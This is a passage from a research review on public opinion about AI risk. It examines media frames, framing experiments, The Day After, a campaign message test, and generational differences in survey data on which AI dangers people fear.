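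Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, comes closer to measuring frequency. He analysed 300,000 words about AI from politicians, officials, companies, advocates, academics and the public in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Four frames dominated: a race along a road, a journey, a war and a building project. Stone wants advocates of safer AI to change their language, so he is not a neutral observer. *Metaphors for AI*, a review of recent research by Making Science Public, also lists war and race among the comparisons researchers keep finding in the media, and notes surprisingly little academic work on pollution metaphors.

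Audiences can hear frequent talk of an AI race without hearing the whole nuclear narrative, in which rivalry leads to the brink of catastrophe and then to treaties. A politician who says the country must win the AI race mentions only the rivalry, so the natural conclusion is to go faster.

### What news stories emphasise

*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared 8,924 news articles about AI with 4,000 on other subjects. Twelve English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East published the articles between January 2022 and September 2024. Two language models stated the moral of each article in a sentence and reduced it to keywords.

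North American articles about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely than those from other regions to carry a cautionary moral about risk, scepticism, exploitation, greed or bias, and they less often carried morals about progress or cooperation. But North American news was more negative in general. About 33% of its AI articles were negative, compared with 41% of its articles on other subjects. After Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone, the gap in cautionary morals shrank to 5.0 points. Most of the gap may therefore reflect a general habit of reporting bad news rather than a particular fear of AI.

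Greed, exploitation and bias are faults of people and companies. Readers who absorbed these morals would probably find misuse and slow social harm easier to believe than loss of control. Piper and Pearman did not survey readers, though, or count comparisons with nuclear weapons, climate change or science fiction. The two language models agreed only moderately on which keywords mattered most, and the articles in the study end two years before the warnings of September 2026.

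Earlier studies of which dangers reporters stressed had similar findings. Ching-Hua Chuan and colleagues examined American newspapers from roughly the decade before 2019 and found more coverage of AI's benefits than of its risks. The five main risks were misuse, ethical problems, job losses, loss of privacy and the technology's own shortcomings. Dennis Nguyen and Erik Hekman studied four English-language outlets from 2010 to 2021 and found that coverage shifted from AI as a research topic or science fiction theme to its economic, social and political effects. Both studies are now dated, but they suggest that for years the press published little about machines escaping control. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) reports that research on news coverage has paid little attention to AI risks as such.

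Frames also help people decide whom to blame. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) combined an analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts with 57 interviews with AI professionals, held in 2021 and 2023. Professionals adopted frames partly because they found it difficult to assign responsibility for AI's effects on society. Older narratives already have culprits, so a writer who borrows one also suggests whom to blame.

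*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) found that Americans' media use and political ideology predicted their views of climate science much better than their views of AI science. This suggests that opinions of AI are less settled, so news frames should be able to change them more easily.

### What happens when researchers vary the frame

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,936 American adults, run in March 2020. Everyone read a definition of AI. Some also read a "social progress" sentence, which said that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems. Others read a "Pandora's box" sentence, which said that AI could "spell the end of humanity". A third group read both sentences and a fourth read neither. Participants also saw pictures of a virtual assistant, a friendly robot, or menacing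 machines from *The Terminator* and an *Avengers* film, or saw no picture.

Participants then said whether they supported developing AI, funding it publicly and banning it, which gave a support score from 0 to 4. The average was 2.59 after the progress sentence, 2.41 after the Pandora's box sentence and 2.50 after neither. Only the difference between the progress and Pandora's box groups was larger than chance would easily explain, and it was small (0.17 standard deviations). Reading that AI might end humanity did not detectably reduce support compared with reading neither sentence.

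The film pictures had no clear effect by themselves, but they mattered in combination with the text. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the film villains with the Pandora's box sentence, and highest, at 2.70, among people who saw Siri and Alexa with the progress sentence. These are the extremes of 16 groups of about 120 people each, so the gap probably exaggerates the true difference. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people may not have known what to conclude from a picture without a sentence to explain it.

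In May 2024, another American experiment replaced the single sentence with a mock news article of just over 400 words. One version described how AI could help with jobs, health care, public safety and education, and the other described the damage it could do in the same areas. On a seven-point scale, people who read about the damage expected AI's effects to be 0.80 points worse than people who read only a definition, and supported further development of AI 0.67 points less. People who read about the benefits expected AI's effects to be 0.40 points better than the definition group did, and supported further development 0.24 points more.

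Part of this effect may come from how the sample was selected. The experiment excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but this rule couldn't apply to the control group, which had no article to read. The final analysis included 1,330 people in the control group but only 829 and 877 in the two article groups, so it probably compared more patient readers with a broader public. The articles also made many specific claims, so the results combine the effects of information and emphasis. Neither article described a catastrophe or compared AI with an older danger.

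In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) linked AI directly to an older danger, climate change. They assigned 2,142 Americans, recruited on Prolific, to read one of four short texts or none. All four texts opened by mentioning the challenges of climate change. Two said that AI could cut energy use in buildings by about 8% by 2050, and emissions by much more if governments also adopted energy-efficiency policies and low-carbon power. The other two said that AI might use as much electricity as a whole country, such as Ireland or the Netherlands. Within each pair, one text cited a scientist and the other a news article.

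On a scale from −100 to +100, people who had read no text rated AI's effect on the environment 8.5 on average. The negative texts lowered that rating by 29.4 points, and the positive texts raised it by 20.5. Whether the source was a scientist or a news article made almost no difference.

The negative texts also changed opinions on topics they did not mention. Their readers rated AI's effect on humanity 10.5 points lower than the control group did, about a third the size of the change in their environmental ratings. Ratings of AI's effect on the reader's own life and work fell by nearly 6 points each, but those results disappeared when the researchers left out their statistical controls. The positive texts had no detectable effect on these broader ratings.

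The next table shows the effect of each negative text as a percentage of the length of its scale, so that readers can compare the three experiments. The comparison is rough because people use different scales differently.

| Experiment | Negative text | Beliefs about the subject of the text | Broader view of AI | Support for regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bingaman and colleagues, 2020 | One sentence | Not asked | −2, within the range of chance | Not asked |
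| Mock article, 2024 | About 400 words | −13 | −11 | +4 |
| Brodeur and colleagues, 2025 | One paragraph | −15 | −5 | +3 |

Longer and more specific texts had larger effects than one alarming sentence. In the two experiments that asked about regulation, the texts changed beliefs about AI several times more than they changed support for regulation. That support was already fairly high, at about 42 on Brodeur and colleagues' scale, so it had less room to rise.

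The experiment by Brodeur and colleagues comes closest of the three to a causal test of whether an older risk narrative affects belief in AI dangers, but it had no comparison group that read equally bad news about AI without the reference to climate change. The fall in ratings of AI's effect on humanity could therefore come from the climate narrative or from any discouraging fact about AI. The text also described AI as a cause of climate change rather than as a similar risk, and the questions did not cover misuse, loss of control or war.

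### How much The Day After changed opinion

All three experiments measured opinion minutes after people had read a short text. A film can reach a whole country at once, and the best-studied case is *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on the Kansas City area. More than 80 million Americans watched it when ABC broadcast it on 20 November 1983. Trippenbach and colleagues, whose message test was mentioned earlier, list it among films that drew public attention to an issue and mobilised people.

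Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak interviewed people at home two weeks before the broadcast of *The Day After* and again afterwards. They reported in *Fallout From The Day After* (1989) that nuclear war became more salient and that people were more likely to say they would take part in activities against it. People also thought they were less likely to survive a nuclear war, were less keen to survive one, and felt less able to prevent it. The intention to act grew most among those who had watched the film.

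Many of these changes appeared across the whole sample, including people who had not seen the film. Schofield and Pavelchak concluded that the publicity and controversy around the broadcast had contributed to its effect. But other events may have been responsible, such as the West German parliament's vote two days after the broadcast to accept new American nuclear missiles. The survey had no comparison group that had missed both the film and the news.

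*Before and after the day after* reports much weaker effects from random telephone surveys across the United States on the evening of the broadcast, before and after it aired. The film did not transform people's views of armaments or nuclear war, and no new movement against nuclear weapons followed. The one surprise was a small gain for President Ronald Reagan, since the film's critics had expected it to damage his arms build-up.

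These findings are compatible because the researchers measured different things. A film can make people think about nuclear war more often and feel worse about it without changing what they want the government to do. It can also affect opinion when fear is already declining. Powell notes in a University of Chicago master's thesis that Americans' expectation of an imminent nuclear war had peaked in 1982, the year before the film.

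The film may have influenced Reagan, who watched it before the broadcast, more than it influenced the public. Craig (2023), in *‘The Day After’*, argues that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to a sharp reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy. Even if Craig is right, Reagan could have changed his mind without a change in public opinion.

*The Day After* dramatised nuclear war, a danger its audience had known about for 38 years, and its effect on opinion was still mixed. It offers no evidence that a film could make unfamiliar dangers, such as those from AI, credible.

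### Why extinction messages might fail

Trippenbach and colleagues believe that warnings of extinction have not mobilised people to demand rules for AI, and offer three psychological explanations.

One proposed explanation is that people avoid thinking about their own death. According to terror management theory, which psychologists developed in the 1980s, reminders of mortality make people defend their existing worldview and push the reminders away. People would therefore notice a message saying that AI will kill everyone and then reject it.

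They also point out that people underestimate exponential growth. In the old story of the chessboard, a ruler agrees to pay one grain of rice for the first square and to double the amount for each square after that, without realising that the last square alone will need more than nine quintillion grains. Some accounts of losing control of AI depend on systems that improve themselves at an accelerating rate, which feels unrealistic to someone who expects steady progress.

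The third explanation is a lack of personal reference. In experiments from the 1970s, people remembered words better when they had considered whether the words described themselves. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that people engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own lives. No one has experienced anything like an AI takeover. Films such as *The Matrix* and *The Terminator* supply images of one, but the researchers worry that these films also make the danger seem like something from a superhero story.

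They recognise that *The Day After* looks like a counterexample, since it was also about mass death. In a footnote they reply that its audience had a personal point of reference. Two cities had suffered nuclear attack, and in 1983 many millions of people still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. On this account, an older danger helps people believe in a new one when they have lived through something similar.

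The footnote fits Europe and Japan better than the United States, where ABC showed the film. No enemy had bombed cities on the American mainland, and the median American in 1983 was about 31, born several years after the war. Many older viewers had seen the ruins while serving abroad, but most of the audience knew them from photographs and school. If that is enough, the advantage comes from availability, and films could in principle give AI dangers the same availability.

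The reply also weakens the mortality explanation, which holds that reminders of death make people reject a message. Viewers of *The Day After* should then have rejected its message, whatever they remembered of the war, but more of them intended to act. Many Labs 4, a replication project in about 20 laboratories, failed to reproduce one of the theory's classic findings. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, reading about extinction from AI made people slightly more willing to believe in it.

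Underestimating exponential growth could make it harder to believe that humans might quickly lose control of AI, but it has no bearing on belief in misuse or war. There is better evidence that AI seems less risky when people are asked about a person rather than society. An October 2025 survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 48.6% of US adults thought AI was very or extremely risky for society, but only 34.7% thought so for the average American.

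Hardly anyone in the Rethink Priorities survey gave science fiction as a reason for rejecting the 2023 statement. Watching science fiction also doesn't seem to turn people against AI. *Artists or art thieves?* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 1,035 Americans, found that watching it predicted support for AI image generators, perhaps because people who like technology also like stories about it.

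Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge inferring that these theories apply to AI, without direct experimental evidence that the mechanisms operate there. Their message test measured which messages people preferred but not why they preferred them.

### The message test

On 20 and 21 October 2025, the researchers asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They had written 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, and each question showed four randomly chosen messages, from which the respondent picked the most and the least compelling. A respondent therefore saw each message about three times. In its simplest form, the score for a message is

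score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) ÷ times shown.

| Theme | Result |
|---|---|
| Jobs | Strongest on average |
| Children | Also strong, and the most consistent across its three messages |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest |
| Inequality | More often among the least compelling |
| Mental health | More often among the least compelling, mainly because of one message |
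| Existential risk | Weakest on average |

Existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

Messages about weapons of mass destruction had middling results but did better than those about extinction, even though they also remind people of death and few Americans have any personal experience of such weapons. Of the three explanations, familiarity with the nuclear narrative would explain the difference, although Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that current worries about global security probably raised the score. There were only three messages per theme, so their wording could also explain the difference.

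The scores, like the choose-three lists of extinction causes, show only relative order, so the theme that came last could still have been persuasive. Respondents also predicted their own behaviour, and nobody checked whether they signed anything. In the researchers' own focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but seldom connected the risk to their own job with political action. They tended to think retraining was their own responsibility.

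The researchers are also campaigners. Trippenbach and Isabella Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to press for action on AI risk, and Jai Bhambra works for the campaign agency Blue State. They have an interest in finding a message that works, but no obvious interest in showing that the extinction message fails. They argue for concrete messages before presenting the test, which they describe as validation.

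Their second piece of evidence is Google search data from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the 2023 statement appeared but remained rare. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported on the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. The timing fits the idea that a concrete story about one person raises interest in rules more than a general warning does, but searches can jump for many reasons.

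A poll from the same month as the message test, by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause in its development until developers had proved it safe. People can support a pause without finding extinction the most compelling reason to contact a politician.

### Whether opinion since September 2026 fits

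In November 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues wrote that there was no strong evidence of growing concern about existential risk. Trends in general attitudes at the time supported this. Pew Research Center (2025) found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023. It was 50% in June 2025, after two years of heavy coverage.

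Later polling casts doubt on the claim that most people dismiss talk of extinction in self-defence. Just after the warnings of September 2026, a large majority of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The comparison with the Pew poll is imprecise, because Pew asked about daily life and Quinnipiac asked about survival. The 2026 warnings may also have been easier to believe than those of 2023, because many people had by then used AI agents and seen what they could do.

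The researchers' main claim, however, was that fear of extinction does not readily become a political priority. The Argument's survey of early June 2026 fits that claim, since far fewer voters ranked AI as a top issue than thought extinction likely. The survey predates the September warnings, so it cannot show whether those warnings changed people's priorities.

People have continued to worry about jobs, which is consistent with the message test. *AI and the future of work* (Duffy, Simperl and Cohen, 2026) reported in May that seven in ten people in Britain were worried about AI's economic effects and six in ten expected it to eliminate more jobs than it creates. Half thought the effect would be worse than a normal recession, which compares AI to a danger most adults have lived through.

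## Whether generations fear different AI scenarios

Most adults have lived through a recession, so they can judge a comparison between AI and a recession. Some other dangers are more familiar to one age group than another. Americans in their late forties or older were at least 12 when the Cold War ended, while younger adults grew up with news about climate change. Different generations might therefore fear different AI scenarios.

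Generations may fear different AI scenarios if people best remember the public events of their youth and find an AI scenario more credible when it resembles the narrative they remember best. Older people would then remember the nuclear narrative best, and younger people the climate narrative. If so, older people should be more inclined to believe that an AI race could lead to war, and younger people that AI could cause slow social harm.

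### Memories of youth

The sociologist Karl Mannheim argued in 1928 that what people live through in early adulthood shapes their outlook for life, because later events never seem as new. Schuman and Scott (1989), in *Generations and Collective Memories*, tested a version of this idea by asking a national sample of American adults to name especially important national or world events of the past 50 years. Age groups named different events, most often ones from their own adolescence and early adulthood.

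Schuman and Rodgers (2004), in *Cohorts, Chronology, and Collective Memories*, reanalysed those answers, given by 1,410 people in 1985, and asked 3,884 people nearly the same question in 2000 and 2001. For each event, they compared people who were between 12 and 29 when it happened with everyone else, controlling for education, gender and race. The table gives odds ratios, so a ratio of 3 means that the odds of naming the event were three times as high in that age group as among other people.

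| Event | Odds ratio, 1985 | Odds ratio, 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Great Depression | 2.82 | 1.30 (could be chance) |
| Second World War | 2.41 | 1.96 |
| Assassination of President Kennedy | 3.06 | 2.42 |
| Vietnam War | 3.61 | 2.10 |

People who lived through Kennedy's assassination but were already past their twenties were among the least likely to name it, along with those too young to remember it. A later review, *Generational Memory and the Critical Period*, covers nine American surveys and six other countries and largely supports the critical-period hypothesis for events that people recall unprompted.

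Some events, such as the 1969 moon landing, showed no age pattern. Drawing on interviews in eight countries, Corning and Schuman conclude in *Generations and Collective Memory* that events on the scale of a revolution affect people of all ages about equally.

People also acquire memories second-hand. Survey respondents mentioned the Depression more often in 2000 than in 1985, although many who had lived through it had died. Schuman and Rodgers suspect that a fall in the stock market had reminded people of it. The most educated respondents were about four times as likely to name the Second World War as those who had not finished high school. A 25-year-old can therefore know the nuclear narrative well from lessons and films.

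### Who carries the nuclear and climate narratives

In 1985, 7% of Americans named the threat of nuclear war as one of two especially important events, and younger people were disproportionately likely to do so. Although the danger dated from 1945, Schuman and Rodgers point to the arms race of the early 1980s and President Reagan's 1983 speech on missile defence, which made the threat prominent just as these people were reaching adulthood.

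By 2000, only 1.1% of respondents named nuclear war, and their year of birth no longer made any difference. If the cohort argument were right, the same people should still have stood out, as they had 15 years earlier. The fear seems to have faded with the collapse of the Soviet Union.

This result is weaker than it looks. Only about 43 people named nuclear war in 2000, too few to show anything but a very strong generational pattern. The question also asked for events, and the superpowers never fought a nuclear war, so someone could know the whole nuclear narrative and still give the Second World War and the fall of the Berlin Wall as their two answers.

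The climate narrative raises a different problem because climate change has no clear beginning or ending date. Schuman and Rodgers could not test changes of this kind, such as the spread of computers, for a peak among people who were young at the time. They expected younger people to name computers more often because the technology was recent, and in 2000 younger people did. Younger people also name climate change more often when pollsters ask about extinction. In YouGov's *Brits agree with Donald Trump* (2016), 39% of young people in Britain chose it as a likely cause of extinction, compared with 31% of all adults. In January 2022, YouGov (2022) found that 52% of Britons aged 18 to 24 chose it, compared with 35% of those aged 65 and over.

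Many young people also find climate change distressing. In 2021 the psychotherapist Caroline Hickman and colleagues published a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. Fifty-nine percent were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. More than half agreed that humanity is doomed.

Hickman and colleagues surveyed only people aged 25 or younger, so their results cannot show that the young are more anxious than their parents. The figures are also several years old and predate the public debate about AI. Some studies found that climate anxiety fell during the pandemic and armed conflicts, which suggests that it is not a fixed trait of a generation. But the survey shows that many young adults already had a story in which ordinary economic activity slowly ruins the future while governments fail to act,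 and accounts of slow social harm from AI are very similar.

### Why one survey cannot separate age from generation

If a survey finds that older people worry less about AI, the reason may be their stage of life (an age effect) or the years in which they grew up (a cohort effect). A single survey cannot separate the two, because everyone who is 70 in 2025 was born around 1955. Events at the time of the survey can also change everyone's answers at once, which is a period effect.

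Repeating the survey helps less than one might expect. The three quantities are linked by

cohort = period − age,

where cohort is a person's year of birth and period is the year of the survey. If belief depends on all three in straight lines, then

belief = *a* × age + *p* × period + *c* × cohort,

and adding any number *t* to *a* and *c* while subtracting it from *p* leaves every prediction unchanged. For example, people might become one point less worried with each year of age. Exactly the same data would appear if each birth year were one point more worried than the one before it and everybody calmed down by one point each calendar year. No sample is large enough to choose between these accounts, so researchers have to assume something about one of the three effects.

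Repeated surveys are more informative when responses peak at a particular age. Americans who were 18 when Kennedy died were 40 in 1985 and 55 in 2000, and in both years' surveys people of about their age were the most likely to name the assassination. The peak moved to older ages as this group aged, which neither ageing itself nor the date of the survey would easily explain.

After the invasion of Ukraine, YouGov recorded an 18-point jump in the share of Britons naming nuclear war. The jump took only weeks, so neither ageing nor the replacement of one generation by another could explain it. This period effect was three times the gap between the youngest and oldest adults in January 2022, when 40% of those aged 18 to 24 and 46% of those aged 65 and over named nuclear war.

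When a survey interviews the same people twice, generational replacement cannot explain changes in their answers. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) compares two American surveys, from February–March and June–July, that share 1,241 respondents. Among those people, opposition to new data centres nearby rose by 12.5 points in four months. But two waves so close together cannot show how a generation's views change over decades.

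YouGov's choose-three list would be the most useful series for this question if the company published it by year of birth. Analysts could then check whether any group keeps an unusual fear of nuclear war as it ages. YouGov has asked Britons about the same dangers since 2016, a period that includes the pandemic, the invasion of Ukraine and the arrival of ChatGPT.

### The August 2025 survey by age

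The American version of that question, asked in August 2025, is the best available evidence of how age groups rank AI against older dangers. The next table shows the share of each age group that chose each of five causes (YouGov, 2025).

| Cause of extinction | 18–29 | 30–44 | 45–64 | 65+ | Youngest minus oldest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 61% | 54% | 50% | 56% | +5 |
| Climate change | 49% | 40% | 25% | 26% | +23 |
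| A pandemic | 20% | 29% | 24% | 31% | −11 |
| A meteor or asteroid | 13% | 23% | 25% | 24% | −11 |
| Robots or AI | 21% | 18% | 15% | 11% | +10 |

Small groups produce large accidental gaps, so each difference needs comparing with its standard error, which measures how much it would typically vary from one random sample to another. The youngest group had 293 members and the oldest 216. YouGov also weighted its respondents to match the population, which makes estimates less precise. The weights had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.851, so the variance grows by a factor, called the design effect, of roughly

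*d* = 1 + 0.851² ≈ 1.72.

The standard error of a gap between two shares *p*₁ and *p*₂, in groups of size *n*₁ and *n*₂, is then

√( *d* × [ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ ] ).

For AI this gives

√( 1.72 × [ 0.21 × 0.79/293 + 0.11 × 0.89/216 ] ) ≈ 0.042,

or 4.2 points. The 10-point gap is therefore about 2.4 standard errors. The same calculation gives 5.8 points for nuclear war, so its 5-point gap is only about 0.9 standard errors, and 5.5 points for climate change, so its 23-point gap is about 4.2. By convention, a gap of more than about two standard errors is unlikely to be chance.

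Older people did not choose nuclear war more often than young people. Young people chose it more, though that gap could easily be due to sampling chance. Splitting the sample at 45, roughly the line between those who remember the Cold War and those who don't, shows the same pattern. About 58% of those under 45 chose nuclear war, compared with about 52% of those 45 and older, when the age groups are pooled by size.

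The age gap on climate change is clear. The gap on AI, at 2.4 standard errors, is probably real, but the list had 11 named causes. If age made no difference to any of them, at least one would still show a gap that large about one time in six. The steady decline across all four age groups makes chance a less likely explanation. The calculation also assumes random sampling, whereas YouGov draws on volunteers, and it applies the whole sample's design effect to each age group.

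The three-choice limit does not explain why young respondents chose AI more often. Among those who gave an answer, the youngest and oldest groups both averaged about 2.3 choices per person. The young used more of their choices on climate change, which left fewer for AI, so the limit would have narrowed the AI gap.

Adults under 30 chose human-made dangers more often than people aged 65 and over did. Nuclear war, climate change and AI together made up 62% of the younger group's picks but only 45% of the older group's. Older people spread more of their picks over pandemics, asteroids, earthquakes and dying bees.

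The pandemic figures fit the cohort argument worst. Americans aged 18 to 29 in August 2025 were between about 12 and 24 when COVID-19 arrived, almost exactly the ages at which events are supposed to have the most lasting effect. Yet they ticked a pandemic least often. The gap was even larger in YouGov's 2022 survey, where 18% of Britons aged 18 to 24 ticked it, compared with 38% of those aged 65 and over. An age effect explains this better, since COVID-19 killed far more old people than young ones. People may also remember the lockdowns vividly without expecting a virus to wipe out humanity.

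### Whether people prefer the analogy they lived through

Even if older people don't fear nuclear war more, they might still use it more readily to understand something new. The nearest test of this idea concerns the Iraq war. In December 2004 a polling company asked 4,068 people in five American states whether that war was more like the Second World War or the Vietnam War. Schuman and Corning (2006) used the question in *Comparing Iraq to Vietnam* to test whether living through Vietnam made people more likely to compare Iraq to it.

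People who had lived through the Vietnam War were moderately more likely to choose Vietnam. Among Republicans, 48% of those who were 12 to 29 in 1968, at the height of the war, chose it, compared with 35% of those born after 1956. Among Democrats, the shares were 89% and 79%. After controlling for party, education, gender, race and state, the odds of choosing Vietnam were 1.61 times as high among people who had lived through the war. A repeat in Ohio in 2005, which randomized the order of the two wars, found the same pattern.

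However, people who were older than 29 in 1968 chose Vietnam about as often as those who were young then. Schuman and Corning attribute this to the difference between recall and recognition. People asked to name an important event think first of events from their youth, but when an interviewer names two wars, anyone who lived through one of them can judge whether it fits.

Politics mattered much more than memory. Overall, 84% of Democrats chose Vietnam, compared with 41% of Republicans, probably because the choice also expressed an opinion of the war. Comparing the AI race to the nuclear arms race could similarly become a way to express whether one trusts the government to win.

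This study is an uncertain guide to AI for two reasons. Respondents compared one war with another, and two wars are much more alike than software and a bomb. The interviewers also supplied the analogies, whereas the public seems to rarely compare AI with nuclear weapons unprompted. A closer test would be to ask respondents whether competition between the United States and China over AI is more like the nuclear arms race or the spread of fossil fuels, and then measure their belief in each AI scenario.

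### Which AI harms each age group expects in 2026

Without such a test, the next best evidence comes from surveys that ask about several harms at once. The Annenberg surveys asked Americans how AI would affect various areas of life over the next ten years. The table shows the share expecting a negative effect.

| Area | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection | 67% | 53% | 41% | 35% |
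| Employment and jobs | 69% | 57% | 60% | 50% |
| Accuracy of online news | 63% | 52% | 51% | 43% |
| Privacy and data security | 72% | 72% | 68% | 64% |
| US competition with China | 45% | 44% | 45% | 36% |

Under-30s were the most pessimistic age group, or tied for it, in every row. This fits half of the prediction, since jobs, news and privacy are all slow social harms. The other half does not fit, because people aged 65 and over were the least likely to expect a bad effect on competition with China, the item closest to an AI race, though 36% of them were unsure.

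Comparing answers within each generation gives the cohort argument a fairer chance, because it removes the general gloom of the young. The argument predicts that

(old on rivalry − old on slow harm) − (young on rivalry − young on slow harm)

will be greater than zero. With jobs as the slow harm, the result is (36 − 50) − (45 − 69) = 10 points, in the predicted direction but small enough to be chance. With the environment it is 23 points, and with privacy it is −1. The answer depends on which slow harm one picks, and the rivalry item is itself ambiguous, since a "negative" effect on competition could mean a dangerous race or only that America falls behind.

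The gap between young and old in the table is by far the largest on the environment, at 32 points. The climate narrative probably contributes to this gap directly, because young people hear that data centres consume electricity and water. They may blame AI for worsening climate change without thinking that AI itself resembles it.

Attitudes to military AI also count against the idea that Cold War memories make people fear machines in war. A Quinnipiac University Poll from March 2026 found that 69% of Generation Z, born between 1997 and 2008, opposed letting the military use AI to select targets, while 24% supported it. Among the Silent Generation, born between 1928 and 1945, 32% opposed it and 47% supported it.

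The nuclear narrative, in which a dangerous weapon also keeps the peace as long as the enemy doesn't get ahead, may help to explain even this result. People who absorbed the idea of deterrence could firmly believe in an AI arms race and conclude that their own side should develop AI faster. But greater trust in the armed forces would produce the same answers, and respondents were not asked how likely a war was.

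### Other reasons for the age gap

Younger adults may expect disasters of all kinds more than older adults do. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. The gap was about as large for climate change, asteroids, an act of God, a worldwide inability to have children and alien invasion, which no generation has lived through. When asked about human extinction from any cause, 62% of the younger group and 29% of the older group were concerned.

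The same survey contains the best evidence for a Cold War effect. Older people were usually less concerned than the young, but the two groups were equally concerned about nuclear weapons and world war. Older people could have kept an old fear, or nearly everyone could find nuclear war frightening, which would leave the young little room to be more afraid. The choose-three question corrects for general gloom, because everyone gets the same number of picks, and older people were no more likely than the young to pick nuclear war. The 2023 ratings are out of date as a measure of concern about AI, which has since risen.

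Familiarity with AI is another candidate. In August 2025, 34% of adults under 30 told YouGov that they understood what AI is "a great deal", compared with 5% of those aged 65 and over. People who know more about AI may find it easier to imagine the harm it could do. YouGov did not publish the extinction answers by level of understanding, but its figures show how strong the effect would have to be. If age itself made no difference,

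gap between young and old = (0.34 − 0.05) × gap between those who understand a great deal and everyone else.

For familiarity alone to explain a 10-point age gap, people who say they are well informed would then have to be about 34 points more likely to select AI than other people, at roughly 44% against 9%. Such a large difference is unlikely, though familiarity could explain part of the age gap.

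People who feel informed about AI tend to be more concerned about it. In the March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 50% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. Yet the generations hardly differed, with between 72 and 82% of each at least somewhat concerned. Regular users were less pessimistic. In the Annenberg survey of June and July, 29% of the people who used AI most expected it to harm the country, compared with 54% of those who had not used it in the past month.

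Politics cannot easily explain the 2025 result, even though younger adults lean left and YouGov reported in September 2026 that concern about AI had risen among liberals. Democrats selected climate change far more often than Republicans did and AI less often, while younger adults selected both more often than older adults did.

### How quickly young people's views changed

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans every year since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. In August 2026, McClain and Park published the share who were more concerned.

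| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

In 2023 older people were 19 points warier than the young by this measure, but the young were twice as likely to fear extinction from AI. Someone can dislike having AI in daily life without believing that it will end the human race, and vice versa. A claim that one generation "fears AI more" is therefore meaningless unless the fear is specified.

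The table also shows how fast the gap between generations can close. It fell from 20 points in 2024 to 4 points in 2026, almost entirely because concern among young people rose by 16 points. Most of the newly concerned must have changed their minds, because the youngest bracket spans 12 years of age and only about two twelfths of its members are replaced in two years. That replacement could have raised the figure by at most about 17 points, and only if every newcomer had been concerned and none of the leavers had.

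Over those two years, concern rose among young people but fell from 56 to 47% among people aged 50 to 64, so something in that period affected the young more than the old. A narrative that each generation absorbed decades ago could not by itself have caused such quick, opposite changes, though it could influence how people react to new events.

Concern about jobs is the most likely cause of the difference between generations. McClain and Park found that the share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73% between 2024 and 2026. Among people aged 65 and over, it rose from 58% to 63%. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll, 81% of Generation Z expected fewer job opportunities, compared with 57% of the Silent Generation.

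Young people may also overestimate how many jobs AI has already eliminated. In Axios' *Youth poll* (August 2026), the answers of Generation Z and young Millennials implied a larger share of job losses from AI than research suggests. Axios read those answers as a sign of suspicion, mistrust and fatalism about AI. Even so, 71% of respondents said they were at least as comfortable with AI as they had been a year earlier.

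Worry about one's own job does not follow age exactly, however. In an Annenberg survey in February and March, 29% of adults under 30 worried about losing their own job or hours to AI, compared with 44% of those aged 30 to 49. The youngest adults were more pessimistic about employment in general than about their own jobs. Those in their thirties and forties may have more at stake, such as a mortgage or an established career.

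The theory of generational memory may apply to AI. Today's young adults are encountering AI mainly as a threat to work, at the age when public events leave the strongest memories. If that experience lasts, people born between about 1997 and 2008 will still be more wary of AI in their forties than other generations are at that age. Pew could test this by reporting its yearly question by year of birth as well as by age. It would take at least another decade to tell a lasting generational view from the worries of people looking for their first job.

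## Whether nuclear and climate histories explain national differences

Countries differ in their experience of older dangers far more than generations within a country do. Japan is the only country that has suffered a nuclear attack. Germany shut its last nuclear power stations in 2023 after decades of protest, while France still gets about two thirds of its electricity from nuclear power. If earlier risk narratives affect which AI dangers people believe, opinion about those dangers should differ between countries with different histories.

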